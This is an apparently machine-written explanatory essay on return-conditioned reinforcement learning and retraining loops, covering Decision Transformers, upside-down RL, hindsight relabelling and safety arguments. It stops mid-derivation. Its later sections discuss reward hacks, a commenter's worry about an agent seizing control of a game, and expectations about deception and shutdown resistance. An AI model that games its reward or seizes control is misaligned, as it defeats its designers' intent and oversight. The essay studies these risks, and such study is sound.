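# Retraining return-conditioned models on their own relabelled rollouts: does the loop bring back optimisation for reward?

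## Return-conditioned models and what a training loop adds

A return-conditioned model is a neural network trained to predict what an agent did in a recorded situation, given the situation and the total reward that followed. After training, a user can enter the present situation and a high reward, then carry out the action the network predicts. Researchers proposed the method as an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system directly toward whatever earns reward. Reinforcement learning sometimes leads to reward hacking, where the system gets a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. A model that only predicts recorded actions seems less likely to do this.

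Many versions of the method repeat the training, though. The model acts, its behaviour and the reward it earned go into the training data, and the model learns again. People disagree about whether this loop brings back optimisation for reward, partly because they use the word "optimisation" for several different things.

### A game with two rooms

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the rule is a neural network. A reward is a number that arrives after an action, and "return" is the standard name for the sum of the rewards over a whole run (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A rollout is the record of one run, with its actions and rewards.

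Suppose a game has two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door. In the first room, red pays 2 coins and blue pays nothing. In the second, red pays nothing and blue pays 3. The best play is red then blue, for 5 coins. A hundred people have played the game. Fifty chose red both times and got 2 coins each, and the other fifty chose blue both times and got 3 each.

Imitation learning fits a policy to those records. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict the next door from what has happened so far, then acts on its predictions. It will go red-red half the time and blue-blue half the time, and average 2.5 coins, just as the people did. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries doors, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to more coins, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Jaeger and Geiger point out that a policy that collects its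 own data can also find solutions that a fixed dataset lacks. In this game that would be red-blue, which none of the hundred people played.

### The Decision Transformer

The best-known form of return conditioning comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on rollouts written as sequences. Each time step has three entries: the return still to come, the situation, and the action. A blue-blue rollout reads "3, room one, blue, 3, room two, blue". A red-red rollout reads "2, room one, red, 0, room two, red", where the return drops to 0 because the 2 coins came from the first door.

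The model is trained to predict each action from the entries before it. If the actions come from a short list of options, training raises the probability of the recorded one. If they are continuous, like the force on a robot's joint, training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. Neither calculation favours a rollout with a total reward of 3 over one with a total of 2, because both are used only as examples of the actions that preceded a given total.

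The preference comes in when a user enters a command, which is the return the model should achieve. The network predicts an action, and a program carries it out, subtracts the reward received from the command, and gets the next prediction. In the two-room game, the model goes blue-blue with a command of 3 and red-red with a command of 2. Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022) observe in *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* that one network can thus play badly, passably or well on request. Without the command, the method is behavioural cloning. Chen and colleagues illustrated the gain over cloning with a shortest-path puzzle, where the model learned to find short routes from random walks alone.

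### Why one round has a ceiling

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns when data are unlimited and the network fits them perfectly. Write β for the behaviour that produced the data, s for the situation, a for an action and g for the commanded return. Then the model's policy is

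$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The model takes the probability of each action in the recorded behaviour, β, and multiplies it by the probability of the commanded return after that action, divided by the overall probability of that return. In the first room of the game, half of the players went blue, and all of them ended with 3 coins. Half of all players ended with 3. A command of 3 therefore gives blue a probability of ½ × 1 ÷ ½ = 1. An action that nobody took has β = 0, so reweighting leaves its probability at zero.

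So a single round can beat the average of its data, with 3 coins against 2.5. It cannot beat the best rollout, at least in a deterministic environment (one where the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome) and with a command that the data contain. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that the starting command has to match the total of some recorded rollout and then falls by exactly the reward received, so the model can only reach a total already in the data. In their example, a player makes three choices and the recorded totals are 75, 80 and 81. The model can at best replay the 81, although splicing pieces of different rollouts together would earn more. When the runs of the policy that generated the data vary in quality, conditioning picks out the better ones, so Liu and colleagues go too far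 when they also write that the method cannot outperform that policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method can find the optimal policy in a deterministic environment, but only if the user commands the best achievable return and that return already occurs in the data. It may occur so rarely that no real dataset would include it. They construct a deterministic game of H moves in which the model favours the worse opening move unless it is commanded to achieve a very high return. Rollouts with returns that high make up at most 10^(−H/2) of the data, which is one in ten billion for a game of twenty moves.

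### Asking for more than the data contain

A user can enter a 5, but no recorded rollout has that label, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the outcome depends on how the network extends the patterns it has learned. In room one it may treat 5 much like 3 and go blue. If it goes red, the command drops to 3 in room two, where the learned patterns conflict, because in the records a remaining 3 went with blue but an opening red went with a second red. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a command far above the data "an extrapolation request", whose answer the training objective does not constrain. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) proves that this difficulty can arise, using a two-step deterministic game. The best total is 2, but the records from the starting position show only totals of 1, and both opening moves appear there with equal weight, so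 the model has no basis for choosing the better one.

The extrapolation sometimes works anyway. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got returns above the best in the data, and they say the model can do this on some tasks. Other commands are impossible to meet. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of a player of the video game Pong who is 19 points down and one point from losing the match, while the command is still for a return of 20.

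Even when the commanded return is closer to the data, the achieved return does not reliably follow it. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on rollouts of a simulated two-legged walker, some from a mediocre policy and some from an expert. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, a command of 100 produced about 70, and a command of 110 produced about 105. The model could imitate either policy but nothing in between. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested commands across the whole range on nine datasets of simulated robots. For the original Decision Transformer, the typical gap between the commanded and achieved scores was 21 points, and on one robot, HalfCheetah, the models tested barely responded to the command. The usual practice is to set the command above the highest possible return, though *Beyond Autoregressive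 RTG* (2026) notes that a command can hurt performance by being too high as well as too low.

### The loop

The loop changes the position because the training data no longer stay fixed. A program sets a command, usually for a high return, and the model acts on it to produce a new rollout. The program then replaces the command in the record with the return the rollout actually achieved, which is called hindsight relabelling. Finally, the model trains on the enlarged data, still by predicting actions from situations and returns. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built agents around this loop in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) applies it to the model of Chen and colleagues.

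Suppose the program commands 5 coins in the two-room game, and the unfamiliar number makes the model erratic. Of twenty rollouts, most are red-red or blue-blue and are relabelled with returns of 2 or 3, but one happens to be red-blue and is relabelled with 5. The formula now applies to a command of 5, and a network that fits its data well will produce red-blue every time it gets that command. The ceiling has moved from 3 to 5, although the model was trained only to predict.

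Now suppose the model answers the 5 with blue-blue in all twenty rollouts. The loop adds twenty more rollouts labelled 3 to the data, and the model learns nothing new from them. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, built a one-step game where the loop gets stuck like this. The action is a number between −1 and 1, the reward peaks at 0, and the starting data lie near the two ends. The Online Decision Transformer never found the peak, but a standard reinforcement learning method, which estimates how the reward changes with the action, found it quickly.

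Their experiments on simulated robots also had mixed results. Starting from mediocre data for a one-legged hopper, the loop raised the score from about 49 to 98. When it started from the rollouts of a random policy, the score rose by 27 points on the hopper and 10 on the walker, did not improve on HalfCheetah, and fell by 6 on a four-legged robot. So the loop can exceed the limit of a single round of training, but only if the model first happens to produce better rollouts.

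### Relabelling and filtering

Relabelling keeps every rollout and corrects its label, whereas filtering discards some rollouts, usually those with low returns, and trains on the rest. The two are easy to confuse because both train a model on its own rollouts and can raise its score.

In the game, a filter that keeps only five-coin rollouts leaves the single red-blue example, and a model that clones it will play red-blue whatever return is requested. A relabelling loop also keeps the red-red rollouts, as correct examples of how to get 2 coins. Brandfonbrener and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because poor rollouts still contain information about how the environment works. The disadvantage is that the model has to learn a policy for each return, while a model trained on the filtered rollouts has to learn only one.

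When the aim is simply a high score from fixed data, filtering the data and conditioning on return perform similarly. Across twelve datasets of simulated robots, Emmons and colleagues report an average of 39.6 for plain cloning, 56.2 for cloning the top tenth of rollouts, and 57.0 for the Decision Transformer, which conditions on return. Commanding a high return seems to act as a filter applied when the model is used. The timing matters in a training loop, because filtering builds the preference for high returns into the choice of training data, whereas pure relabelling trains on everything and leaves that preference to the command.

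After relabelling, the data show a different command from the one the model was following when it chose its actions. Training by prediction tolerates this mismatch. According to *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026), it is a problem for policy-gradient training, a reinforcement learning method that relies on how probable each action was when the model took it, because relabelling gives the method the wrong probabilities.

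Systems often combine the two techniques. *Online Decision Transformer* relabels its rollouts but starts with only the highest-return ones from the original data, and Arulkumaran and colleagues describe versions that favour the most rewarding rollouts when storing or sampling them. An improvement in such a system does not establish what relabelling does by itself.

### Three things that "optimisation" can mean

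Srivastava and colleagues write that their method does not search for an optimal policy. Chen and colleagues argue that the Decision Transformer does not explicitly optimise a learned objective, and so does not need the safeguards that keep other methods from exploiting errors in such an objective. Yet Arulkumaran and colleagues say that a model trained in the loop can learn to maximise reward. These statements are compatible because "optimisation" covers three separate claims.

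One claim is that the policy improves, meaning that its expected return rises from one round of training to the next. Another is that training selects whatever raises reward. If a fault in the two-room game made a hidden door pay 50 coins, such training would favour that door as soon as some rollout went through it, regardless of what the designers intended. The last claim is that the finished model pursues reward itself, choosing actions because it expects them to be rewarded.

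A model can score higher with training without being selected for reward, and selection for reward need not produce a model that pursues it. A network that clones a strong player will score higher as it trains on more of that player's games, though its training includes no reward figure and it would not use the hidden door unless the player did. A table with two entries, "room one: red" and "room two: blue", could be the end product of intense selection for coins, yet it contains no predictions about coins. Return-conditioned models are a less obvious case, since they take a reward figure as an input and have to learn something about what leads to it. Still, a model that earns 2 coins when the command is 2, even though it could earn 5, is following an instruction rather than pursuing coins.

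There are three competing views of the loop. The first is that it keeps the safety of prediction, because each round only fits the model to actions that somebody, or the model itself, has already taken. The second is that it is a form of reinforcement learning. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) supports this with an analysis in which imitating successful runs amounts to a cautious step of policy improvement. The third is that the loop does not reliably improve anything. Supporters of this view can cite *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022), which studies environments where chance affects the outcome.

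## How the main training loops work

The two-room game left out several choices that the designer of a loop has to make: which rollouts to keep in the training data, what to command next, and where variety in the model's behaviour will come from. These choices can favour high returns even when the loss (the quantity that training reduces) measures only errors in predicting actions.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

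Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the principles of the method in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, and Srivastava and colleagues turned them into a working algorithm. Many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, which predicts the return from a situation and an action. The upside-down version instead takes in a situation and a return and produces an action.

Its command specifies a return and a horizon, the number of steps allowed for earning that return. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate why the horizon matters with a small environment that starts with a choice of two actions. The first gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only action gives −1. The second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second action satisfies a command for "1 in one step", while the first satisfies "1 in two steps", since 2 minus 1 is also 1.

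In an environment this small, a program can find the right action by counting:

$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here N is the number of recorded stretches of play that began in situation s, lasted d^h steps and earned a total of d^r, and N^a is the number of those that began with action a. Larger environments rarely produce the same situation twice, so a neural network has to estimate the ratio. Its loss is

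$$L = -\sum_t \log B(a_t \mid s_t, d^r_t, d^h_t)$$

where a_t is the recorded action at step t, and d^r_t and d^h_t are the return and the number of steps that actually followed. Relabelling is therefore built into the loss, because the original command never appears in it. Srivastava and colleagues trained only on stretches that ran to the end of an episode (one complete run of the task), since they wanted high totals for whole episodes.

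Training starts with 30 or 50 episodes of random actions. The program then repeatedly updates the network and collects new episodes. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, each cycle consists of 150 updates followed by 20 new episodes. At each step of an episode, the program samples an action from the network's probabilities, lowers the commanded return as in the Decision Transformer, and shortens the horizon by one step. Sampling varies the agent's behaviour, so some episodes turn out better than others.

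The buffer, the store of episodes used for training, keeps only those with the highest returns so far. For LunarLander it held 600. To choose the next commands, the program takes a set number of the best episodes, 100 in this case. It sets the horizon to their average length and picks a return at random between their average return and one standard deviation above it. If their returns averaged 180 with a standard deviation of 20, the next commands would specify returns between 180 and 200. As better episodes enter the buffer, the commanded returns rise too. For a swimming robot task, the best setting used only the best episode. One episode has no spread, so the program always commanded the best return so far and relied on random variation to beat it.

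Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they added the ranked buffer and the choice of commands to steer learning towards high returns. Their algorithm therefore combines relabelling with filtering.

### How well it worked

The tests covered four tasks, with 20 training runs for each algorithm on each task. The baselines were established reinforcement learning algorithms, with DQN and A2C used for tasks with a short list of actions and TRPO, PPO and DDPG for tasks with continuous actions. On LunarLander, every algorithm passed the score of 200 that counts as solving the task. The upside-down method did about as well as DQN there, but it learned more slowly than A2C and ended with a lower score. It clearly beat DQN and A2C on TakeCover, a video game about dodging fireballs. On the swimming robot, it beat TRPO and PPO and matched DDPG, whose scores were erratic.

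Upside-down reinforcement learning did worst at balancing a two-part pendulum on a cart. The baselines typically solved this task within a million steps. Most upside-down runs eventually reached the maximum score of about 9,300, but some had not after five million steps, and one stalled at the start.

Srivastava and colleagues then withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. The baselines became unstable, slowed down or failed. On LunarLander, only A2C still reached a good score, and only with a few of the settings they tried. The upside-down method kept much of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved, coming close to PPO's result with ordinary rewards. This makes sense because the method labels an action with the total reward that followed it, whether that reward came early or late. A value function usually learns from one step to the next, so a reward at the end of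 a long episode takes many updates to influence the early actions. The comparison somewhat favoured the upside-down method, because Srivastava and colleagues searched for new settings only on LunarLander, and the baselines' old settings may have suited delayed rewards badly.

The same training loop can produce an agent that follows commands or one that plays well almost regardless of them. For one LunarLander agent, the correlation between the requested and achieved returns was about 0.98, even though its later training had used mostly high-scoring episodes. Two agents trained on the delayed-reward version differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. One also followed its commands closely, while the other scored above 200 for almost any command and did worse only when the requested return was very low.

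A network that receives the command as just another input can learn to ignore it, especially early in training, when all the episodes are about equally bad. Srivastava and colleagues got more reliable results from networks that multiply the signals from the situation by the command, which makes the command harder to ignore.

### Related methods

Relabelling is older than these loops. Srivastava and colleagues trace it to work by Kaelbling in 1993, and Andrychowicz and colleagues revived it in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. If a robot has to push a block to one spot and pushes it to another, the attempt earns no reward. But it does show how to reach the second spot, so the program stores it with that spot as the goal. Hindsight experience replay gives these relabelled records to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which still learns from rewards. The upside-down method drops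 that algorithm and only predicts actions.

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, from Ghosh and colleagues in 2019, also relies on prediction alone and has the agent collect its own data. Its commands are situations to reach, such as a position for the block, and they stay fixed during an episode. A higher return is always better than a lower one, but one block position is better than another only if somebody wants the block there. The loop can make the agent better at reaching the positions it is given, but nothing built into the loop favours one position over another.

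Kumar and colleagues published reward-conditioned policies in 2019, shortly after the upside-down method. The two are so similar that Jaeger and Geiger treat them as one technique. Kumar and colleagues used no explicit horizon and gave less weight to rewards further in the future. They also offered a version that conditions on the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than a value function predicted. This version performed better, but it brings back the value function, which the other loops avoid.

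Srivastava and colleagues point out a mismatch in the simpler version. In training, each step is labelled with the return still to come, but when the agent acts, the commanded return stays fixed for the whole episode. In a game that pays 1 point per step for 100 steps, the training records pair step 90 with a remaining return of about 10. An agent told to get 100 still sees 100 at step 90, a combination that never occurred in training. The upside-down method avoids this by subtracting each reward from the commanded return as it arrives.

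A newer variant generates a whole policy for a given return. *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to take in a return and produce a policy meant to achieve it. The program adds noise to the policy's weights, runs the noisy policy, and stores it with the return it actually earned. To stop common returns from dominating training, the program groups stored policies by return and samples from the groups. The method matched a more complex method on the one-legged hopper, with a return of about 2,070, and did slightly worse on the swimmer, with 300 against 320.

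### The Online Decision Transformer

The Online Decision Transformer starts from existing data, whereas the upside-down method starts from random play. Its first stage trains a Decision Transformer on recorded rollouts as usual, except that the model predicts a probability distribution over actions. For a robot joint, it outputs an average force and a spread around it. Sampling from this distribution makes the loop's new rollouts vary. *Online Decision Transformer* also tests a version that always outputs a single action, and that version's performance on the hopping robot eventually declined. The first stage is short because a model that fits its data too well may explore less. It takes 5,000 to 10,000 updates, compared with 100,000 for a model that gets no further training.

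Ordinary training on predictions would gradually shrink the spread, so the algorithm sets a floor under it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi_\theta) \ge \beta$$

The left side is the prediction loss for a model with weights θ. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted actions are, and β is the entropy floor. The floor applies to the average over a window of 20 steps, so the model can be nearly certain at one moment if it is more random at others. In practice, the program adds an entropy bonus to the loss and adjusts the size of the bonus. In one run on the hopper, entropy stayed above the floor and the bonus shrank to zero, leaving only the prediction loss.

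Each round of the second stage then works as follows:

1. The program enters a high command, and the model acts for one full episode.
2. The new rollout enters a buffer, usually of 1,000 rollouts, and the oldest one leaves.
3. The program relabels the rollout.
4. The model gets 300 updates on stretches of rollouts drawn from the buffer.

The exploration command is twice the expert return. On the hopper, it was 7,200, while the test command was 3,600. The doubling made little difference. With exploration commands equal to the expert return, the final score on the hopper's medium data was 95.7 instead of 97.5, and the largest drop on any dataset was about 5 points. Commands well above double made the results slightly worse and less consistent. Taking commands from the returns already in the buffer, as the upside-down method does, also gave worse results.

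The buffer is the more important difference from the upside-down method. It starts with the highest-return rollouts in the original data, but after that the program removes rollouts by age, whatever their return. After 1,000 episodes, the buffer contains only the model's own rollouts, good or bad. A mild bias remains because the program draws long rollouts more often than short ones, and on a robot that earns reward until it falls over, longer rollouts usually have higher returns. Even so, this loop is much closer to pure relabelling than the algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues, so its results are more useful for judging what relabelling does.

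### What the loop gained

The main tests used four simulated robots and two kinds of recorded data. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, and "medium-replay" data come from the whole training history of such a policy. The table uses the usual scale, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The averages for the recorded rollouts come from Yan and colleagues. The other columns come from *Online Decision Transformer*, which reports results after 200,000 further steps of practice.

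| Data | Recorded rollouts | After first stage | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 67 | 98 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 87 | 89 |
| Walker, medium | 62 | 72 | 77 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 15 | 69 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| Ant, medium | 80 | 91 | 91 |
| Ant, medium-replay | 31 | 87 | 92 |

The loop added about 50 points across the eight datasets, or about 6 per dataset. More than 30 of those points came from the hopper's medium data, and the average gain on the other seven was under 3. In most cases, conditioning on a high return had already produced most of the final score before the loop began. In a maze task where a four-legged robot earns a single point for reaching its goal, the score on the simplest version rose from 53 to 88.5.

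*Online Decision Transformer* also reports that its gains on the eight robot datasets were about nine times those of IQL, a reinforcement learning method that also starts from recorded data. That ratio overstates the loop's advantage, because IQL started higher and the two finished almost level. IQL's total score rose from 592 to 598, while Online Decision Transformer's rose from 555 to 605.

A follow-up study found the same limits. In *OnDeFog*, Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026) used the loop to train robots that lose some of their sensor readings, and compared it with a similar method that learned only from the original data. On medium data the loop did slightly worse, except on the hopper. They suggest that the model failed to find rollouts better than the ones it already had, so the buffer's quality may have dropped as new rollouts replaced old ones. This would be less likely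 in the upside-down method, where a poor episode would not displace a better one.

The loop also changed how the model responded to commands. After the first stage on the hopper's medium data, a higher command produced a higher return up to a threshold. After the loop, that threshold had fallen to roughly an eighth of what it was, and above it almost any command produced about the same return. *Online Decision Transformer* suggests that the model may have settled on a single policy. A likely reason is that every new rollout came from the same exploration command, so as the model became more consistent, the buffer held fewer low-return examples. The finished model is then more like an ordinary policy trained for a high score than a model that can produce whatever return is requested.

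### Why the loop stalls without relabelling

*Online Decision Transformer* tested relabelling directly by training the model on the hopper's medium data with and without it, five times each, keeping everything else the same. Without relabelling, the model soon stopped improving, at a mediocre score. This was the dataset with the largest gain, so relabelling accounts for a good part of the loop's best result.

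A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the records keep the command of 7,200, and under that command the model leans forward 70% of the time in some situation. Out of a hundred new records, about seventy will show it leaning forward, all labelled 7,200. A model that fits those records will lean forward 70% of the time, which is what it did already. In general, when a model trains on its own fresh actions under the command that produced them, the updates cancel out on average:

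$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, g)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)\right] = 0$$

The term in brackets is the change in the model's weights that would make action a more likely. Rollouts that went well and badly have the same label, so nothing in the data distinguishes them.

With relabelling, if leaning forward led to a return of 3,000 and leaning back led to 1,500, the model learns to associate each action with a different return, and a high command can then favour leaning forward. The labels are almost the only way the model gets information about reward in this loop.

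### Adding a reinforcement learning signal

Yan and colleagues think this route is too indirect. The model learns how the action should change when the command changes. To improve, it needs to know how the return would change if the action changed, and the first relationship does not generally reveal the second. They therefore added a signal from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It trains two extra networks, called critics, to predict the return from a situation and an action. The new loss is

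$$\left\| \mu(s, g) - a \right\|^2 - \alpha\, Q(s, \mu(s, g))$$

where μ(s, g) is the action the model chooses, a is the recorded action, and Q is a critic's prediction. The left term is the familiar prediction error on relabelled data. The right term pulls the model towards actions for which the critic predicts a higher return, with a weight α of only 0.1.

On twelve robot datasets, including four from random policies, the original loop finished with an average score of 55 and the combined method with 88. The gap was wider on tasks with a robotic hand, where the averages were 39 and 88. On one of these tasks, hammering in a nail, the starting data came from a policy that imitated demonstrations, and the original loop scored 0.8 while the combined method scored 126.

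The supervised part was still useful. On the robotic hand, training with the TD3 signal alone made the model forget what it had learned, and its average fell to 32. On the walking and running robots, TD3 alone did almost as well as the combination. The supervised part seems mainly to keep the policy near behaviour that already works.

Performance also depends on the critic. When Yan and colleagues replaced TD3 with the older DDPG, the average on the twelve robot datasets dropped to 23, far below the original loop. They attribute this to DDPG's instability. TD3 guards against critics that predict too much reward by using the lower of its two predictions, and DDPG does not. Chen and colleagues said the Decision Transformer could do without this kind of safeguard, but adding a critic makes it necessary again.

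Yan and colleagues also tried to rescue the supervised loop by raising the command gradually, but this did not work. In another experiment, an expert policy controlled the hand for the first part of each episode, and its share shrank as training went on. This gave the loop much better rollouts to learn from, but it still failed on the hammer task. So supplying a few good rollouts may not be enough. Yan and colleagues think the likely cause is that the expert-level data were too scarce and the model could not improve on them by random variation.

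These tests again showed the upside-down method's tolerance of infrequent rewards. When rewards arrived only every fifth step, the supervised loop's average on the twelve datasets fell slightly, from 55 to 53. The combined method's average fell more, from 88 to 76, but remained much higher.

Yan and colleagues' maze results are less trustworthy. They report a score of 16 for the Online Decision Transformer on the simplest maze, where the original paper reported 88.5 and a 2026 replication got 89. Yan and colleagues subtracted 1 from every maze reward during training, which may have hurt a model that takes returns as input.

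### Training without relabelling

The 2026 replication comes from *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, which drops the supervised loss from the loop. Yan and colleagues had tried PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, but it failed. The newer paper's explanation is that relabelling produces the wrong probabilities.

PPO and its relative GRPO reuse actions that an earlier version of the model chose. To correct for changes in the model since then, they weight each action by the ratio

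$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)}$$

which compares the action's probability now with its probability when the model chose it. Suppose the model chose an action under a command of 7,200, when its probability was 0.50, and the probability is now 0.52. The ratio is 1.04, which is a small correction. Now suppose the rollout earned only 1,500 and the program relabels it. Under a command of 1,500, the old model might have given that action a probability of 0.01 and the new one 0.03. The ratio becomes 3, although the model has hardly changed under the command it actually followed. With relabelling switched on, GRPO improved for a while on the hopper and then collapsed, and on a task where the robotic hand opens a door it learned nothing.

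The solution was to keep the original command in the records. This stalls a supervised loop, but policy-gradient methods do not need labels to tell good rollouts from bad ones. GRPO resets the simulator to the same point several times, lets the model continue in different ways, and compares the results. For a continuation with reward r, it calculates

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

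over the group. Training makes actions from above-average continuations more likely and actions from below-average ones less likely. The model still receives a command, but training no longer ties that number to the return the model achieves.

The paper reports results for five methods trained on 17 datasets, with three runs each. "Start" is the Decision Transformer's score before any practice, and "with TD3" is the combination from Yan and colleagues.

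| Average score | Start | Supervised loop | With TD3 | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, random data | 13 | 20 | 82 | 108 | 107 |
| Robots, medium and medium-replay data | 60 | 85 | 111 | 117 | 130 |
| Robotic hand | 14 | 8 | 98 | 65 | 109 |
| Mazes | 58 | 77 | 100 | 24 | 97 |

The fifth method, IQL, is not in the table. It beat the supervised loop everywhere except in the mazes.

The supervised loop improves the policy when the starting data are decent, gaining 25 points on the medium and medium-replay sets. That gain is larger than in the original paper, partly because the models started lower. The loop gained only 7 points from random data, and on the robotic hand the policy ended below its starting score.

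PPO and GRPO took several times to tens of times as many environment steps as the other methods, which gave them an advantage. The main form of GRPO also needs simulator resets, which are impossible for most real robots, although a variant with a critic performed well without them. Comparing the supervised loop with the version that adds TD3 is fairer, because both reuse and relabel stored rollouts. Adding the signal from TD3's critic raised the average from 20 to 82 on random data and from 8 to 98 on the robotic hand. On these tasks, supervised training on relabelled rollouts, without the critic, is a weak way to raise returns, especially when the model starts with little behaviour worth repeating.

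## The case that the loop keeps the safety of prediction

The supervised loop is slow to find better ways of earning reward. It may be just as slow to find ways of cheating, which is partly why some people who work on AI safety like it. Sam Marks set out the case in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), a forum post about the Online Decision Transformer. Marks describes the safety arguments as sketches and isn't confident in all of them, but thinks they are plausible enough to deserve experiments.

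### What a model can pick up from people

Marks draws an analogy with image generation. A program can adjust an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat, but the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, draws an ordinary cat when given the caption "cat". Marks expects a similar difference between agents. An agent that maximises a reward may bring about a very strange world that happens to score well, while a return-conditioned model trained on human play should act like a person who gets a high return.

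A return-conditioned model learns from records before it acts, so it doesn't have to knock over vases to discover that they break. It can also pick up values that the reward leaves out. If the people in the records never knocked over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if breaking one doesn't lower the reward, because conditioning only reweights behaviour that the data contain. It is also unlikely to use a reward hack that none of those people used. For the same reason, Marks expects deception and resistance to being switched off to be rare. Unfortunately, new and better strategies are also rare, and the model can't do much better than the best people in the records.

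Fine-tuning the model with a policy gradient would lift that ceiling, but Marks thinks it would probably ruin the safety advantages. The loop might do less damage to them. Marks compares it to an artist who starts by imitating great painters and then increasingly imitates her own earlier work, until she has a style of her own.

Marks expects the model to explore through small variations on human behaviour, such as slightly misjudging an angle in the game Breakout, which should make its experiments more predictable than those of an agent that starts from scratch. Marks also expects a new behaviour to spread slowly, because at first it appears in very few of the records, although a commenter on the post disputed this. If the reward comes from a model that keeps learning from human judgements, people could give low ratings to the first clumsy attempts at deception before deception began to look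 normal. Designers might also be able to control how fast behaviour changes, for instance by always drawing half of the training data from the original human records.

This argument requires a task where people can demonstrate safe behaviour, even if they do the task badly. Marks thinks running a kitchen or a company might qualify, but is less sure about managing a smart power grid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, only requires people who can judge the results. The experiments on the loop so far don't really test the argument, because their starting data mostly came from partly trained policies or random actions and so contained few human values to preserve.

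Safety also trades off against improvement. The more accurately a model copies people, the less often it tries things they wouldn't. Marks points out that the entropy floor in *Online Decision Transformer* forces the model to copy imperfectly. It would be useful to know whether the model's natural errors provide enough variety without the floor.

### Setting the command

Marks considers three ways to choose the command. The simplest is to ask for a fixed return that the designers would be happy with, which makes the agent something like a satisficer, which aims for a good enough result. The second, which Marks likes best, is to ask for a high percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th, and to raise the command as the returns improve. This resembles a quantiliser, which samples from the top fraction of a reference distribution of behaviour instead of seeking the maximum. The third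 is to favour higher returns exponentially, by multiplying each rollout's usual probability by exp(return).

The percentile and exponential rules give very different results when a rare rollout has a very high return. Suppose half of the rollouts in the two-room game earn 2 coins and half earn 3, but one in a billion goes through a faulty door that pays 50. Sampling from the top 5% can multiply the probability of any rollout by at most 20, so the agent uses the door about once in fifty million games. The exponential rule multiplies the door's probability by e^50, about 5 × 10^21, before normalisation, so the agent uses the door almost every time. This is why Marks distrusts the exponential rule and says it feels much more like an optimiser.

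The commenter also worried that, under the percentile rule, an agent that has to hit a modest target might seize control of the game to guarantee exactly that score. Marks replied that this describes a different kind of agent, one that chooses whatever makes the commanded return most likely. A return-conditioned model instead imitates the earlier rollouts that ended with that return.

Suppose 90% of past rollouts used an ordinary method that reaches 100 points one time in ten, 1% used a hack that always reaches 100, and the rest never reached 100. An agent that maximises its chance of 100 points would always use the hack. But nine in ten of the rollouts that reached 100 were ordinary, so a model conditioned on a score of 100 uses the hack only 10% of the time. So Marks is right about what the model learns, but conditioning still makes the hack ten times as common as it was in the data.

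### The link to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In an appendix, Marks shows that the exponential rule leads to the same policy as a standard form of reinforcement learning, which includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When developers fine-tune a language model for reward, they often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the new policy near the original model.

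Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the original model produces a rollout τ, r(τ) for its return, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[r(\tau) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of π from π₀. Now define a new distribution that favours high returns exponentially:

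$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

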